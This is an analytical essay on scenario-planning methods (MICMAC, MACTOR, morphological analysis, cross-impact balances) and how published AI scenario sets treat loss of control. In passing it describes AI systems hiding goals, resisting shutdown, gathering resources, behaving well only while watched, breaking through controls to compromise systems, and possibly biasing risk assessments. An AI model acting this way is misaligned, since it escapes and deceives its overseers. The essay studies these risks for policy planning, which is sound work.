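Adding up ranks gives all four scenarios the same weight, which resembles judging them equally likely. This is awkward for a school that avoids probabilities. Derbyshire (2017), in *Potential surprise theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, defends avoiding them by drawing on the work of the economist G. L. S. Shackle, who saw an "essential unity" between his own ideas and Shell's scenarios.

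Shackle distinguished repeatable choices from what he called crucial decisions, which change the situation so much that nobody can face the same choice again. A company that insures a million cars can learn how often they crash, but a government that chooses a weapons system cannot learn from repetition, because its adversaries respond with new weapons. Seeking binding limits on AI is also crucial in this sense, since even a failed negotiation would change what the United States and China expect of each other.

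For such decisions, Shackle proposed asking how hard it is to believe that an outcome will happen. Decision-makers compare each option's gains and losses in light of this degree of disbelief, paying particular attention to extreme outcomes. The probabilities of rival outcomes must add up to 1, so a group that adds Drift to its set must lower the probabilities it gives the other scenarios. But degrees of disbelief have no fixed total, so the group can find Race, Thaw and Drift all easy to believe.

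The main alternative is Leonard Savage's theory of subjective expected utility, in which a probability expresses a degree of belief and doesn't require repeated events. Derbyshire objects that economists who follow Savage treat fundamental uncertainty as if it were ordinary risk. His argument establishes that the unit has no record of similar decisions from which to calculate frequencies, but it doesn't show that the unit cannot sensibly consider cooperation less likely than rivalry. The unit needs a judgement of this kind to choose between emergency capacity and binding limits, and a group that only finds Race and Thaw both plausible has not made one.

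Plausibility is more useful earlier, when the group decides which scenarios to write, because a low probability is a poor reason to leave out an irreversible outcome. But people tend to find unfamiliar things implausible, and a vivid story can make an unlikely future easy to believe. *Adapting scenario planning to create an expectation for surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version of intuitive logics that goes beyond both probability and plausibility.

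### AI scenarios on axes and from workshops

Many recent AI scenarios use two axes, which reflect the audience. O'Reilly's *Scenario Planning for AI and the Jobless Future*, for readers worried about work, uses the speed of AI progress and the speed of adoption. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2025) pairs AI progress with the development of workers' skills. The Centre for Future Generations places five scenarios according to how fast AI progresses and how concentrated its development is. None of these axes represents whether people can control AI systems, so the scenarios can cover that question only in their storylines.

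The first two exercises also look for actions that suit every quadrant. The World Economic Forum's "no-regret" strategies include investing in data governance and starting small before scaling up what works. A company can reasonably want such advice, but it does not help with choices that depend on which of the four futures arrives.

Wharton's set, *Four Scenarios for AI in 2030* (Snyder, November 2026), is also written for business leaders. It begins with recent signals that point in different directions, including AI agents that broke through their controls and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. All four trajectories have the same date and type of decision-maker, so whether they call for different choices depends on who is using them. A company can decide what to automate and whom to hire, but it cannot negotiate a treaty or give itself the legal power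 to shut down a competitor's AI. The government unit would have to score its own three options in each trajectory to find out whether the set is diverse for its purposes.

Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, published a contributor's set of scenarios for 2040 that deals with control more directly. One axis is whether people can refuse AI, and the other is whether AI can refuse people. In the quadrant the contributor considers healthiest, people can choose whether to deal with AI, and AI systems refuse illegal or unethical orders. On the second axis, the unit would need to separate refusing to help with a crime, which is a safeguard, from refusing an order to shut down, which is a loss of control.

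Governments have used more than two uncertainties. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* covers whether AI will remain controllable, how much autonomy people will grant it and how far nations will cooperate. Aldane (2026), in *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*, describes its five scenarios as a tool for testing policies. They fall into three groups, in which AI progress slows, continues or takes off. Unless a single scenario includes both good and poor control, showing both under each kind of progress would take at least six scenarios, so a set of five has to leave out at least one combination.

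In March 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and Canada's Privy Council Office held a one-day workshop in Ottawa. About 30 people took part, including intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. They received a background paper beforehand that already contained the uncertainties and scenarios, so they did not have to build a set from their own notes. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, describe how the organisers combined three variables. AI capabilities could follow five trajectories, from a stall to exponential growth, people could control the systems or not, and there could be many leading developers, two or one. That gives 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 combinations, from which they selected five scenarios:

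- **AI Stall:** AI in 2030 is barely more capable than today, but easier to control.
- **Precarious Precipice:** AI is much more capable but short of human level in some key abilities, and mostly controllable.
- **Hypercompetition:** two or more developers control superintelligent systems.
- **Hyperpower:** one developer controls the only superintelligent system.
- **Rogue ASI:** nobody can control one or more artificial superintelligences (ASIs).

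Cass-Beggs and da Mota give reasons for their selection, which makes it unusually easy to trace. They kept only the controllable versions of the stall and of continued fast progress, because weaker AI seems easier to control and because controllable AI would spread further and create more opportunities for misuse. The unit linked pace to control in the same way, and it too left out slow progress with inadequate control. Cass-Beggs and da Mota consider human control of superintelligence highly unlikely, but they kept two scenarios that assume it because some companies and policy makers are counting on it. Their scenarios therefore show much more about what might happen if control turns out better than expected than if it turns out worse in weaker systems. Precarious Precipice partly fills this gap, since its systems are not fully reliable and people may gradually lose influence as they hand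 over more decisions.

The scenarios lead to different choices. In AI Stall, the main advice is to promote the use of AI and strengthen cyber defences. Precarious Precipice calls for monitoring AI research to prevent a sudden jump to superintelligence, and for the means to pause that research. All three superintelligence scenarios call for international cooperation, though with different aims. Rogue ASI also requires emergency plans to isolate or destroy data centres and keep society running without the internet, but Cass-Beggs and da Mota consider prevention far safer. Among the unit's options, Rogue ASI favours binding limits, with emergency capacity as a backup.

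The scenarios mostly leave out geopolitical context, which Cass-Beggs and da Mota list among the variables readers may wish to vary themselves. Yet their responses to the most dangerous scenarios rely on cooperation between the leading AI powers. If those powers refuse, Cass-Beggs and da Mota advise other governments to lay the foundations of an agreement that the leading powers could join later. The five scenarios don't cover whether that would work in time, although a change in US–China relations alone can change the unit's best option.

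## Ranking drivers and mapping actors in La Prospective

The two-axis technique doesn't require scenario builders to ask how each driver affects the others, so they can easily leave out one as important as US–China relations. In La Prospective, a group has to answer that question for every pair of drivers. The group then works out who can influence the most important drivers and what each of these actors wants before it builds scenarios.

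### Godet's sequence

Arcade, Godet and colleagues, in *Structural Analysis with the MICMAC Method & Actors' Strategy with MACTOR Method*, divide the process into three stages. In the first, the group describes the system and uses MICMAC to find the drivers that influence it most. (The name is a French abbreviation for cross-impact matrix multiplication applied to classification.) In the second, the group uses MACTOR to map the goals, alliances and power of the actors who control those drivers, and to identify conflicts whose outcomes are still open. In the third, it turns these open questions into scenarios. Morphological analysis combines the possible answers and removes incompatible combinations, then the SMIC program uses experts' probability estimates to identify the most likely of the remaining scenarios.

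The resulting scenarios describe what could happen, regardless of what the planners want. The organisation then decides which future it wants and what strategy could lead to it. A group can also use any of the tools alone. Futuribles recommends MICMAC for identifying key variables and structuring a group's thinking, but warns beginners against using the tools in Godet's toolbox indiscriminately.

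### Direct and indirect influence

MICMAC starts from a list of up to about 80 drivers, which the group gathers from meetings and interviews and defines in writing. For every pair, the group asks whether each driver directly influences the other, and scores the influence in each direction from 0 (none) to 3 (strong). Seventy drivers produce 70 × 69 = 4,830 questions. Arcade and colleagues recommend a group of no more than 12, who need two or three days for the scoring alone. The whole analysis takes three to six months.

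The government unit in the illustrative case has only five drivers and 20 scores to settle. In this illustrative matrix, each row shows how strongly one driver influences the others:

| | Research | Alignment | Developers | US–China | Autonomy | *Influence* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Automated AI research** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | *8* |
| **Alignment methods** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | *4* |
| **Concentration of developers** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | *5* |
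| **US–China relations** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | *3* |
| **AI autonomy in critical systems** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | *2* |
| *Dependence* | *4* | *2* | *3* | *5* | *8* | |

The sum of a driver's row is its direct influence on the others, and the sum of its column is its dependence on them. US–China relations score 3 on automated research because rival governments press their developers to move faster. They score 0 on AI autonomy in critical systems because they affect it only through faster research, if at all. The group should leave out such indirect links when the intermediate driver is on the list, as well as links between two drivers that move together only because a third affects both. These rules help with the bundling problem in intuitive logics because somebody now has to score the link between automated research and alignment methods and defend the score.

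To find indirect influence, MICMAC multiplies the matrix by itself. Each cell of the square adds up the two-step routes from one driver to another, and each route counts as the product of its two scores. For example, US–China relations have an influence of 3 on automated research, which has an influence of 3 on autonomy, so the square shows 3 × 3 = 9 where the original matrix had 0:

| | Research | Alignment | Developers | US–China | Autonomy | *Influence* |
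|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Automated AI research** | 8 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 7 | *26* |
| **Alignment methods** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | *9* |
| **Concentration of developers** | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 | *19* |
| **US–China relations** | 0 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 9 | *24* |
| **AI autonomy in critical systems** | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | *8* |
| *Dependence* | *18* | *7* | *16* | *21* | *24* | |

US–China relations rise from fourth place to second because the only driver they affect directly is the one with the most influence on the others. The ranking stays the same for routes of three, four and five steps. Arcade and colleagues find that rankings usually settle by four or five steps, and the MICMAC program never goes beyond nine steps.

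In a larger example, the African Futures project ranked 65 drivers of an African country's development. The nature and quality of state intervention rose from eighth place to second once the analysts counted indirect influence, while rapid urbanisation fell from second to seventh. The country's capacity for economic management came first in both rankings.

### How much the scores can bear

Arcade and colleagues estimate that about 80 per cent of a MICMAC analysis confirms what the group already thought, and they see the surprising 20 per cent as its main benefit. But a surprising rank may result from one doubtful score rather than a discovery. For example, if the unit lowered the influence of US–China relations on automated research from 3 to 2, their total in the square would drop from 24 to 16, and the concentration of developers would take second place with 18. If the unit varied only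 its top two drivers, it would then leave out US–China relations and lose the contrast between Race and Thaw.

A panel gives some protection against one person's odd score. In *Key mechanisms for chlamydia control in Guangdong, China*, a public-health study, experts scored each pair separately, discussed their differences and took the median. At least two of them had to agree. But if three experts score a link 3, 3 and 2, the median still drops to 2 if one of the 3s is changed to a 2.

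Arcade and colleagues answer the charge of false precision by arguing that the pattern of links matters more than the exact strength of each, especially in a complex network, so a group gains little by refining its scores. This may well be true with 70 drivers, but not with the unit's five. If every score above zero becomes 1, US–China relations rank only fourth in the squared matrix. The unit should therefore publish its ranking with the scores that would overturn it.

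A more serious problem is that MICMAC ranks drivers by their influence on other drivers, while the unit wants to know which ones affect its choice. Analysts normally plot influence against dependence and sort the drivers into four groups. In the square, US–China relations and automated research are above average on both, which makes them "relay" variables, so any action on them can rebound through the rest of the system. Alignment methods are well below average on both, which makes them "autonomous", a group that analysts often feel free to exclude. Yet in the illustrative case, monitoring fails only when alignment methods are inadequate. The unit should keep any driver that can change its best option, whatever its rank.

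MICMAC also handles feedback awkwardly. By convention the diagonal of the matrix stays empty, so the matrix can't directly record AI research speeding up AI research. Squaring the matrix does reveal loops that pass through other drivers, such as a race in which faster research increases rivalry and rivalry speeds up research. To include the direct loop, the unit could split automated research into two drivers, the ability of AI systems and the share of research they do. It would then have to record the influence of each on the other, although Arcade and colleagues advise that when two drivers influence each other, the group should normally record only the more direct influence.

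Finally, the scores record neither the sign of an influence nor its timing. A 2 for the influence of automated research on US–China relations could mean that the research drives the two governments apart or frightens them into an agreement, and the effect could come in a month or a decade. Arcade and colleagues report that attempts to add signs and delays "never proved of real interest", partly because the information is hard to get and the models become unmanageable beyond about 20 variables. The unit has only five drivers, so it could add both, and it has good reason to try because the choice between emergency capacity and binding limits may depend on the sign of the link between automated research and US–China relations.

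### Who wants what, and who can get it

Most of the unit's drivers depend on what particular actors do, and MACTOR is Godet's tool for studying those actors. The group begins with a table of each actor's aims, constraints and means of acting on each of the others. From this table it lists the contested objectives and records in a matrix whether each actor supports them (+1), opposes them (−1) or is neutral (0). The group then multiplies this matrix by its transpose (the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged) to count how often any two actors agree or disagree. Later versions weight each position from −4 to +4 by how much the actor cares about the objective.

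Arcade and colleagues illustrate this with air transport around Paris, which Godet's team studied in the 1970s. Scheduled airlines and charter companies took the same side on aircraft specifications and noise standards, but opposed each other on traffic rights and package flights. The group then scores each actor's influence over every other from 0 to 4. It also counts influence through an intermediary, which is only as strong as the weaker of the two links:

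total influence of *i* on *j* = direct influence of *i* on *j* + the sum, over every intermediary *k*, of min(influence of *i* on *k*, influence of *k* on *j*)

By this measure, local residents' associations had the second-greatest influence in the system, because they influenced the most powerful actor, the state. The charter companies ranked weakest, which fits an aviation magazine's description of Europe's charter companies in December 1989 as "on their last legs". This match is weaker evidence for MACTOR than it looks, because Godet's team already knew much of what had happened when it developed the method after 1985 and redrew the original table of actors from memory.

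The unit could use the same formula to examine whether anyone could carry out a shutdown order. Suppose it lists four actors: its own government, AI developers, power companies and AI systems. The government has an influence of 3 over both the developers and the power companies. The developers have an influence of 4 over the AI systems, and the power companies have an influence of 2. The government has no direct influence over the systems, but its indirect influence is min(3, 4) + min(3, 2) = 5. If the developers and power companies lose control of the systems, those last two scores fall to 0, and so does the government's total. Emergency capacity depends on these two scores, and writing them down lets a sceptic challenge them.

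An AI system's objectives are much harder to enter. Actors often conceal their own strategies, so Arcade and colleagues suggest asking them about one another. The unit could ask developers and independent testers about an AI system, but they may not know its aims either. If the system simply does what its operators want, giving it its own row counts the operators' power twice. If it is determined to avoid being shut down, its score on the shutdown objective should be −4. A compromise score of −2 would describe a mildly reluctant system, which nobody expects. If the analyst is unsure, the unit should run the analysis once for each possibility, as with the role-play in intuitive logics.

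The unit also has to decide how many AI actors there are. Arcade and colleagues faced the same question with airlines, which they could have treated as one actor or divided by size, nationality or legal status. They recommend 10 to 20 actors as a workable compromise. Thousands of copies of one AI system might behave as a single actor, or different developers' systems might cooperate against their operators. The unit would also need a new table for each phase of a scenario, because some of the AI systems that matter most in 2035 will not exist when it fills in its first table in 2027.

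One rule of MACTOR would mislead the unit. Arcade and colleagues say that, for the sake of coherence, an actor cannot fight another over one objective while counting on its support for a second. But the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear weapons while competing on almost everything else. A unit that followed the rule would dismiss an AI agreement between rivals, even though binding limits require one.

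### Players instead of scores

Analysts can test some of these scores with role-play games, which Bishop and colleagues trace to the war games of the 1950s. RAND now runs such games about AI on a platform called Infinite Potential, and its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has held hundreds of them.

*Infinite Potential* (Sytsma et al., 2026) brings together 26 games that RAND ran between April 2025 and May 2026. The games used two scenarios, one about an economic crisis and one about business and civil society. In nearly every game, players from government, companies and civil society warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers and overwhelm existing safety nets. The report concludes that the disruption could outpace every tool the government now has.

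This finding is less firm than the number of games suggests. Both scenarios had AI causing severe economic disruption, so the games cannot show how likely such disruption is, and 26 groups responding to the same two scenarios are not 26 independent tests. The games are better evidence of how unprepared officials and executives feel once they have to respond. That is closer to RAND's purpose, which Girven, one of the report's authors, describes elsewhere as preparedness rather than prediction. He also values the moments when players hesitate, which a table of scores would not record.

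RAND's national-security games include a narrower range of actors than MACTOR, which gives every actor a row in its matrices. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a game in which a simulated National Security Advisor leads the players through a crisis that could also be a step towards transformative AI. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, in which the players form a committee of senior American officials and recommend a response to the president. Because the players all advise the same government, these games can show how American officials might disagree with each other, but they are less useful for finding out how the Chinese government or a power company would react.

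However, MACTOR only works with moves and interests that somebody has already thought of, while a player in a game can do something nobody expected. The two methods can correct each other. The unit could fill in its table, stage a game in which it orders a shutdown, and change the scores if, for instance, the player running the power company refuses because hospitals would lose electricity.

### Published studies of AI

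Researchers have published very little that applies these tools to advanced AI. There appears to be no MICMAC study of AGI or loss of control in English, French or Spanish, and no MACTOR study of AI in any language. Secrecy may be part of the reason, since Arcade and colleagues say that recent analyses of actors are almost always confidential. Spanish-speaking planners have had instructions for the tools since at least 2000, when Godet, Monti and colleagues published *La caja de herramientas de la prospectiva estratégica*, a Spanish edition of the toolbox.

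The nearest example, *Futures Studies on Artificial Intelligence Development in Iran* (Mohebbi and Torfi, 2025), covers a single country. Mohebbi and Torfi asked 12 experts, three academics and nine people from the public and private sectors, to compare drivers for a MICMAC analysis. They then used the program ScenarioWizard to build four scenarios for 2035. AI development stagnates in AI Vacuum, flourishes in AI Renaissance, grows unevenly in AI Mirage, and grows more steadily through international partnerships in AI Transactions. They conclude that the outcome depends heavily on government support and infrastructure, and recommend that Iran aim for AI Transactions.

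These scenarios might help an Iranian ministry decide where to invest, but they would be of little use to the unit. They differ mainly in how far Iran develops AI, and hardly at all in whether people can control it. The drivers do include "challenges of technological singularity", a phrase that normally refers to runaway AI progress, but the risk Mohebbi and Torfi give as an example is a breach of privacy.

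Other researchers have borrowed parts of the approach. *Strategic Motivators for Ethical AI System Development* (2025) uses MICMAC to classify current motives for developing AI ethically. Ruiz-Ruiz, Fernández-Peñuelas and colleagues drew on Godet's techniques to explore AI in Latin American higher education over ten years, using a chatbot as their source. A chatbot can suggest drivers quickly, but it cannot replace a panel whose members know different things and disagree.

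### A recommended path

Because Godet stresses desirable futures, scenario builders need normative scenarios as well as exploratory ones. They can reason back from the goal, a technique called backcasting, or start from a recommended policy and work forwards. Participants at a June 2024 workshop in Washington applied backcasting to AI (RAND, 2025).

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a long example of a normative AI scenario, though it is not presented as La Prospective. It recommends a course of action called Plan A, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, all AI research becomes public so that other countries can see what is happening and enforce limits, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Superintelligence arrives in 2040. In a launch post with the same title, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026)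 explain that it would have arrived in 2030 without decisive action by the two governments.

Plan A is presented as a recommendation and not a prediction, but it also predicts the consequences of the policies it recommends. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that in the scenario America makes only good choices, while everyone else behaves naturally and tries to thwart it when they have reason to. A reader can therefore share the plan's goals and still doubt that China would react as the scenario predicts.

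The AI Futures Project argues that most AI policy proposals fail once somebody tries to write a detailed and plausible story in which they succeed. Even the plan in *AI 2040* works only just in time. The unit could write such a story for binding limits and mark every point where success depends on luck.

According to Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* (2026), a company's guide to the scenario, the authors put the chance of Plan A at 3 to 15 per cent. They consider Plan D, one of four alternatives, the most likely at 25 to 50 per cent. Plan A's low odds are not a reason against recommending it to the American government, which can raise them by following the recommendation. The odds matter more to the unit, which cannot make that choice. But the unit should not use them as its estimate of US–China cooperation, because the two governments could agree on something much less ambitious.

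A normative scenario also depends on whose wishes it expresses. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes people eventually handing control to AI systems once they are certain the systems are fully aligned. Someone who wants people to stay in charge permanently could accept every prediction in *AI 2040* and still reject its goal. A group using La Prospective would have to settle this disagreement before choosing a strategy.

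Tóth Csaba, a reader who admired the scenario, replied to the launch post with a list of political assumptions he thought the scenario left unstated. For example, it seems to assume that by 2028 American leaders will see AI as a race with China towards superintelligence. He also found no path in which the US government takes over the AI companies, although he thought the government had the legal means and strong political motives to do so. In a MACTOR table, such a takeover would merge two actors with different goals into one, so the unit would have to redraw the table and work out the alliances again.

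## Combining driver states and removing inconsistent scenarios

Once the drivers are ranked and the actors mapped, somebody still has to decide which driver states can occur together. In intuitive logics, whoever writes a storyline decides this, often without noticing. Morphological analysis, which Godet's sequence uses at this point, makes the decision a separate step. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining the Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, credit the method to the Swiss astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky, who wanted a way to structure problems with many dimensions that nobody could quantify. La Prospective adopted it later.

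### Forming and checking the combinations

*Projections of Earth's technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu, 2024) uses morphological analysis to imagine human technology in 1,000 years, as a guide to what astronomers might look for on other planets. The researchers state the problem exactly and divide it into parameters, which correspond to drivers. They then list the possible values of each parameter in a table, and each combination of one value per parameter is a scenario. One of their tables has two kinds of economy (scarcity or plenty), four kinds of politics (rule by one, few, all or none) and two kinds of society (hierarchical or distributed), which gives 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 combinations. They check the values against one another and eliminate scenarios that contradict themselves or seem too unlikely. With a second table for technology, they end up with ten scenarios.

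They set human extinction aside before drawing up either table, because they were interested in societies that still function, so it does not appear among the combinations they removed. Builders of AI scenarios can miss loss of control in the same way, by wording the question so that it assumes people are still in charge.

Analysts usually check pairs of states instead of whole combinations. If two states cannot hold together, analysts can remove every combination that contains both. This saves no work for the government unit, whose five two-state drivers form ten pairs with four pairings of states each, because it would have to judge 40 pairings to check 32 combinations. It saves work when there are more drivers. Ten two-state drivers have 1,024 combinations but only 180 pairings. Checking pairs can miss a conflict that arises only when three states occur together, so a group has to look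 for those conflicts separately.

The unit checks its 40 pairings and finds no contradictions, so all 32 combinations remain. Alignment methods can be adequate or inadequate whoever does the research. Rival governments can have few developers or many, and a power company can hand its grid to a system that nobody has aligned. Haqq-Misra and colleagues look for parameters that are independent of each other but have many internal connections, and these two aims conflict. The more independent the drivers are, the fewer combinations a strict check can remove. To reach a set that people will read, the unit has to drop possible combinations that it considers unlikely or unimportant.

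Assumptions can enter the analysis at this step. Suppose somebody in the unit argues that alignment hardly matters while people still do most AI research, because the systems will be weaker. The unit agrees and drops the eight combinations with human-led research and inadequate alignment, which leaves 24. One of the eight is Drift, the scenario in which slow research fails to solve alignment and AI runs critical systems anyway. Monitoring failed in 12 of the original combinations and fails in eight of those that remain, all with automated research. Anyone who studies the remaining set will conclude that monitoring is safe as long as people do the research, but this follows from the assumption the unit used to drop the combinations.

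### Cross-impact balances

A yes-or-no check cannot record that two states are compatible but unlikely to last together. Cross-impact balances use scores instead, and keep a combination only if each driver's state is the one the others most support. Despite the name, the method doesn't estimate probabilities, as Gordon and Helmer's cross-impact analysis does. Ross (2026), in *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*, sets out the rule, which Weimer-Jehle published in 2006:

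support for state *l* of driver *j* = the sum, over every other driver *i*, of the score that *i*'s current state gives to *l*

A scenario is consistent if no driver has a better-supported state than the one it is in. Ties pass.

The unit's MICMAC matrix already gives the strength of each influence, but not its sign. In the illustrative table below, a positive score supports the state at the head of the column and a negative score supports the opposite state. To keep the table small, we assume that all the signs in a row reverse when that row's driver is in its other state. A full matrix would score every state separately.

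| | Automated research | Inadequate alignment | Few developers | US–China rivalry | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI research is automated** | | +1 | +2 | +2 | +3 |
| **Alignment is inadequate** | 0 | | 0 | −1 | −3 |
| **Developers are few** | +1 | −1 | | −1 | −2 |
| **The US and China are rivals** | +3 | 0 | 0 | | 0 |
| **AI autonomy is high** | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | |

The unit has a reason for each sign. For example, automated research leaves less time for alignment and lets the leading companies pull ahead. Inadequate alignment makes power companies wary of handing over their grids and gives the two governments a common danger. A treaty can cover a small number of developers more easily.

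In Thaw, automated research adds 2 to the support for rivalry and low autonomy adds 1, while inadequate alignment and the small number of developers each subtract 1. The total is +1, which favours rivalry, so Thaw fails because its governments cooperate. Race has the same states on those four drivers, but its governments are rivals, so it passes on this driver, as it does on all the others.

Only four of the 32 combinations are consistent. One is Race, and another is a version of Race with adequate alignment and high autonomy. In the other two, people do the research, many developers compete and governments cooperate. One of these has inadequate alignment and low autonomy, and the other has adequate alignment and high autonomy. Calm narrowly fails the consistency check because human-led research favours many developers and Calm has few. Drift fails it on three drivers.

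The unit has therefore lost Thaw, the only one of its four original scenarios in which binding limits are the best option. It has also lost every combination in which AI runs critical systems without adequate alignment. That result depends heavily on the −3 in the table, which assumes that operators notice when alignment is inadequate. The assumption would be false for a system that behaves well only while its developers are watching.

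If the unit decides that automated research frightens governments into an agreement instead of driving them apart, and changes the +2 for rivalry to −2, no combination passes the consistency rule. Ross reports Salo and colleagues' criticism that such rules can admit very few scenarios or none.

However, the failure is informative, because it turns the unit's four scenarios into phases of a single history. Ross's version of the method moves an inconsistent scenario towards a consistent one by changing one driver at a time, always the one whose state falls furthest short of the best-supported alternative. If the unit starts from Race with the −2 in place, the frightened governments reach an agreement, which produces Thaw. The agreement returns research to people, alignment methods catch up, and the result is Calm. Rivalry comes back once the danger has gone. Several changes later, many suppliers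 are running critical systems, as in Tangle, and rivalry then speeds up research again. After 18 changes the sequence returns to Race and repeats.

These steps do not correspond to dates. Ross describes runs through time as "structured expert judgement" and warns against treating them as validated projections. The loop also assumes that people can take AI research back from AI systems whenever the scores favour it. They could not do so after a permanent loss of control, so the unit would have to stop the sequence by hand at any combination it considers irreversible. Such a combination may fail the consistency test, because even a brief phase can do irreversible harm.

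### Who supplies the scores

A panel may well disagree about whether automated research leads to rivalry or agreement. If half its members score the link +2 and half −2, the average is 0, and with a 0 in that cell no combination passes. Averaging therefore removes the four scenarios that half the panel believes in, so the unit should run a separate matrix for each score, as it would for an AI system whose aims are in doubt. Ross's more general remedy is to draw the scores repeatedly from a range of possible values and look for outcomes that are rare under the central matrix but plausible under others.

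A large matrix takes a long time to fill in. Fourteen drivers with three or four states each can need nearly 2,000 scores, so the unit may want to ask an AI system for them. Ross illustrates the extended method with a decarbonisation pathway whose data come from expert panels simulated by AI. The unit could use such a panel to find out quickly which scores change when the question is worded differently, so that people could spend their time on those. Agreement within the panel would be weak evidence, because experts simulated by one model share its training and its blind spots. The unit would also be relying on an AI system to judge how dangerous AI systems are. If the system acts strategically, it could bias the scores that matter most.

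### Four scenarios from 15 million combinations

Kilian and colleagues built their AI scenarios from 14 drivers, including the speed of take-off, international governance and the type of technical risk. They report 47 driver states and 15,116,544 combinations, but these figures are inconsistent. They calculated the combinations from four drivers with four states each and ten with three, which makes 46 states, and elsewhere they report 42 states. If one of the three-state drivers had a fourth state, bringing the total to 47, there would be about 20 million combinations.

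The exact number matters little, because the study did not examine whole combinations. Kilian and colleagues asked people to rate the likelihood and impact of each state on its own. They received 79 responses on likelihood but only 42 on impact, which many experts found too speculative to judge. They recruited at universities, AI companies and organisations that study existential risk, and through AI alignment forums and conferences, so people already worried about AI were probably over-represented. They acknowledge a strong Western bias.

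The likelihood ratings are not probabilities, because the ratings for four alternative speeds of take-off (0.55, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.33) add up to 1.88. Kilian and colleagues combined the ratings by averaging them. For example, AGI scored 0.51 and a competitive take-off scored 0.55, so the pair received 0.53. If these were probabilities, the figure for the pair could not be higher than the 0.51 for AGI alone.

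They scored 1,120 such pairs, although 47 states form only 1,081 different pairs, so either some pairs appear twice or the number of states is wrong. They then used k-means clustering, an algorithm that sorts points into groups around a number of centres chosen by the user. They asked for four groups and turned each into a scenario:

- **Balancing Act:** slow progress, with AI development spread widely and advanced AI more than 40 years away.
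- **Accelerating Change:** progress that outpaces institutions, as blocs of countries and a few large companies compete.
- **Shadow Intelligent Networks:** systems of limited ability that become capable, and hard to control, by working together.
- **Emergence:** a sudden take-off in a secretive national programme during an arms race.

The clustering grouped pairs by the similarity of their ratings, which did not measure whether their states fit together. Two states could end up in the same scenario because both would be dangerous, even if neither makes the other more likely. This helps explain why Emergence combines so many high-impact states. The consistency check did little to prevent this, since the only example of an inconsistent pair that Kilian and colleagues give is a state paired with itself.

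They also found that ratings for an arms race, weak governance, fast take-off and AI that seeks influence tended to rise and fall together. They interpret such correlations as links between the drivers. But the pattern may only show that some respondents were more pessimistic than others about everything.

The set includes Shadow Intelligent Networks, a scenario that many other sets lack. Its main risk is that AI systems pursue the wrong goals, although no single system is very capable. A planner who had only the Emergence scenario would associate that risk with sudden breakthroughs.

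### The British government's five scenarios

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) checked combinations more directly. It grouped 27 uncertainties into five: capability, ownership and access, safety, use, and the geopolitical context. Taking two extremes for each gave 32 combinations. It then compared every extreme with every other and removed the combinations it found especially implausible or incoherent, which left 13. After experts voted, it chose five that were diverse and interesting enough. The method chapter does not list the 19 rejected combinations, so outsiders cannot check them.

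The safety axis contained assumptions before the team combined anything. At its "more safe" end, models are aligned and interpretable, and people have put AI into critical systems only where they trust the safeguards. At the other end, alignment is poor and AI runs some critical systems anyway. The axis merges two of the unit's drivers, so Tangle, which has adequate alignment and high autonomy, doesn't fit properly at either end.

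The team deliberately excluded new British government policies, so that officials could test their own ideas against the scenarios. It also excluded largely benign futures, because most of the experts it consulted thought a good outcome would require such policies. The unit needs the first exclusion, because it could not compare its three options if a scenario already contained one of them. But the second will tend to make acting look better than waiting, because it leaves only difficult futures in the set.

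In June 2026 the Government Office for Science published a revised set. It separated the effect of AI on jobs from the adoption of AI, which made six uncertainties, and scored each from 1 to 5. Six five-point scales allow 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. The Office says it used the same method as before, but gives no new count of combinations or survivors. Instead, it explains how the new scenarios differ from the old ones. Four of the five have a close predecessor, and Augmented Growth is new. These are the published scores, where 5 for security means that AI systems act as intended and misuse is limited:

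| | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Slow Burn** | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **Open Frontier** | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| **Augmented Growth** | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| **Transformation Economy** | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| **Take-Off** | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Severe misalignment is central only in Take-Off, the fastest scenario. There, the leading AI system has acquired hidden goals during training, resists human control and runs critical systems, while its developers dismiss the warning signs. Slower progress is not necessarily safe. In Open Frontier, operators occasionally lose control of AI systems, which then gather resources, evade shutdown and cause service outages. But these incidents are secondary to the misuse of freely available models by criminals and hostile states.

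The largest gap in the set is that no scenario combines roughly human-level AI with poor security. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks and generally does what its operators intend. Yet in its own review of the evidence, the Office expects that human-level capabilities "will therefore likely precede robust alignment solutions". Both scenarios are coherent because they describe the safety research that let alignment catch up, but the set never shows what happens if AI reaches human level on schedule and that research fails. That case would be among the most important for the unit, because monitoring might fail without a sudden take-off to serve as a warning.

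Users can widen the gap by dropping more scenarios. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios for its own planning, it assumed high capability and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. This suited its questions about health services, but it removed Open Frontier, the only scenario besides Take-Off that includes rogue systems.

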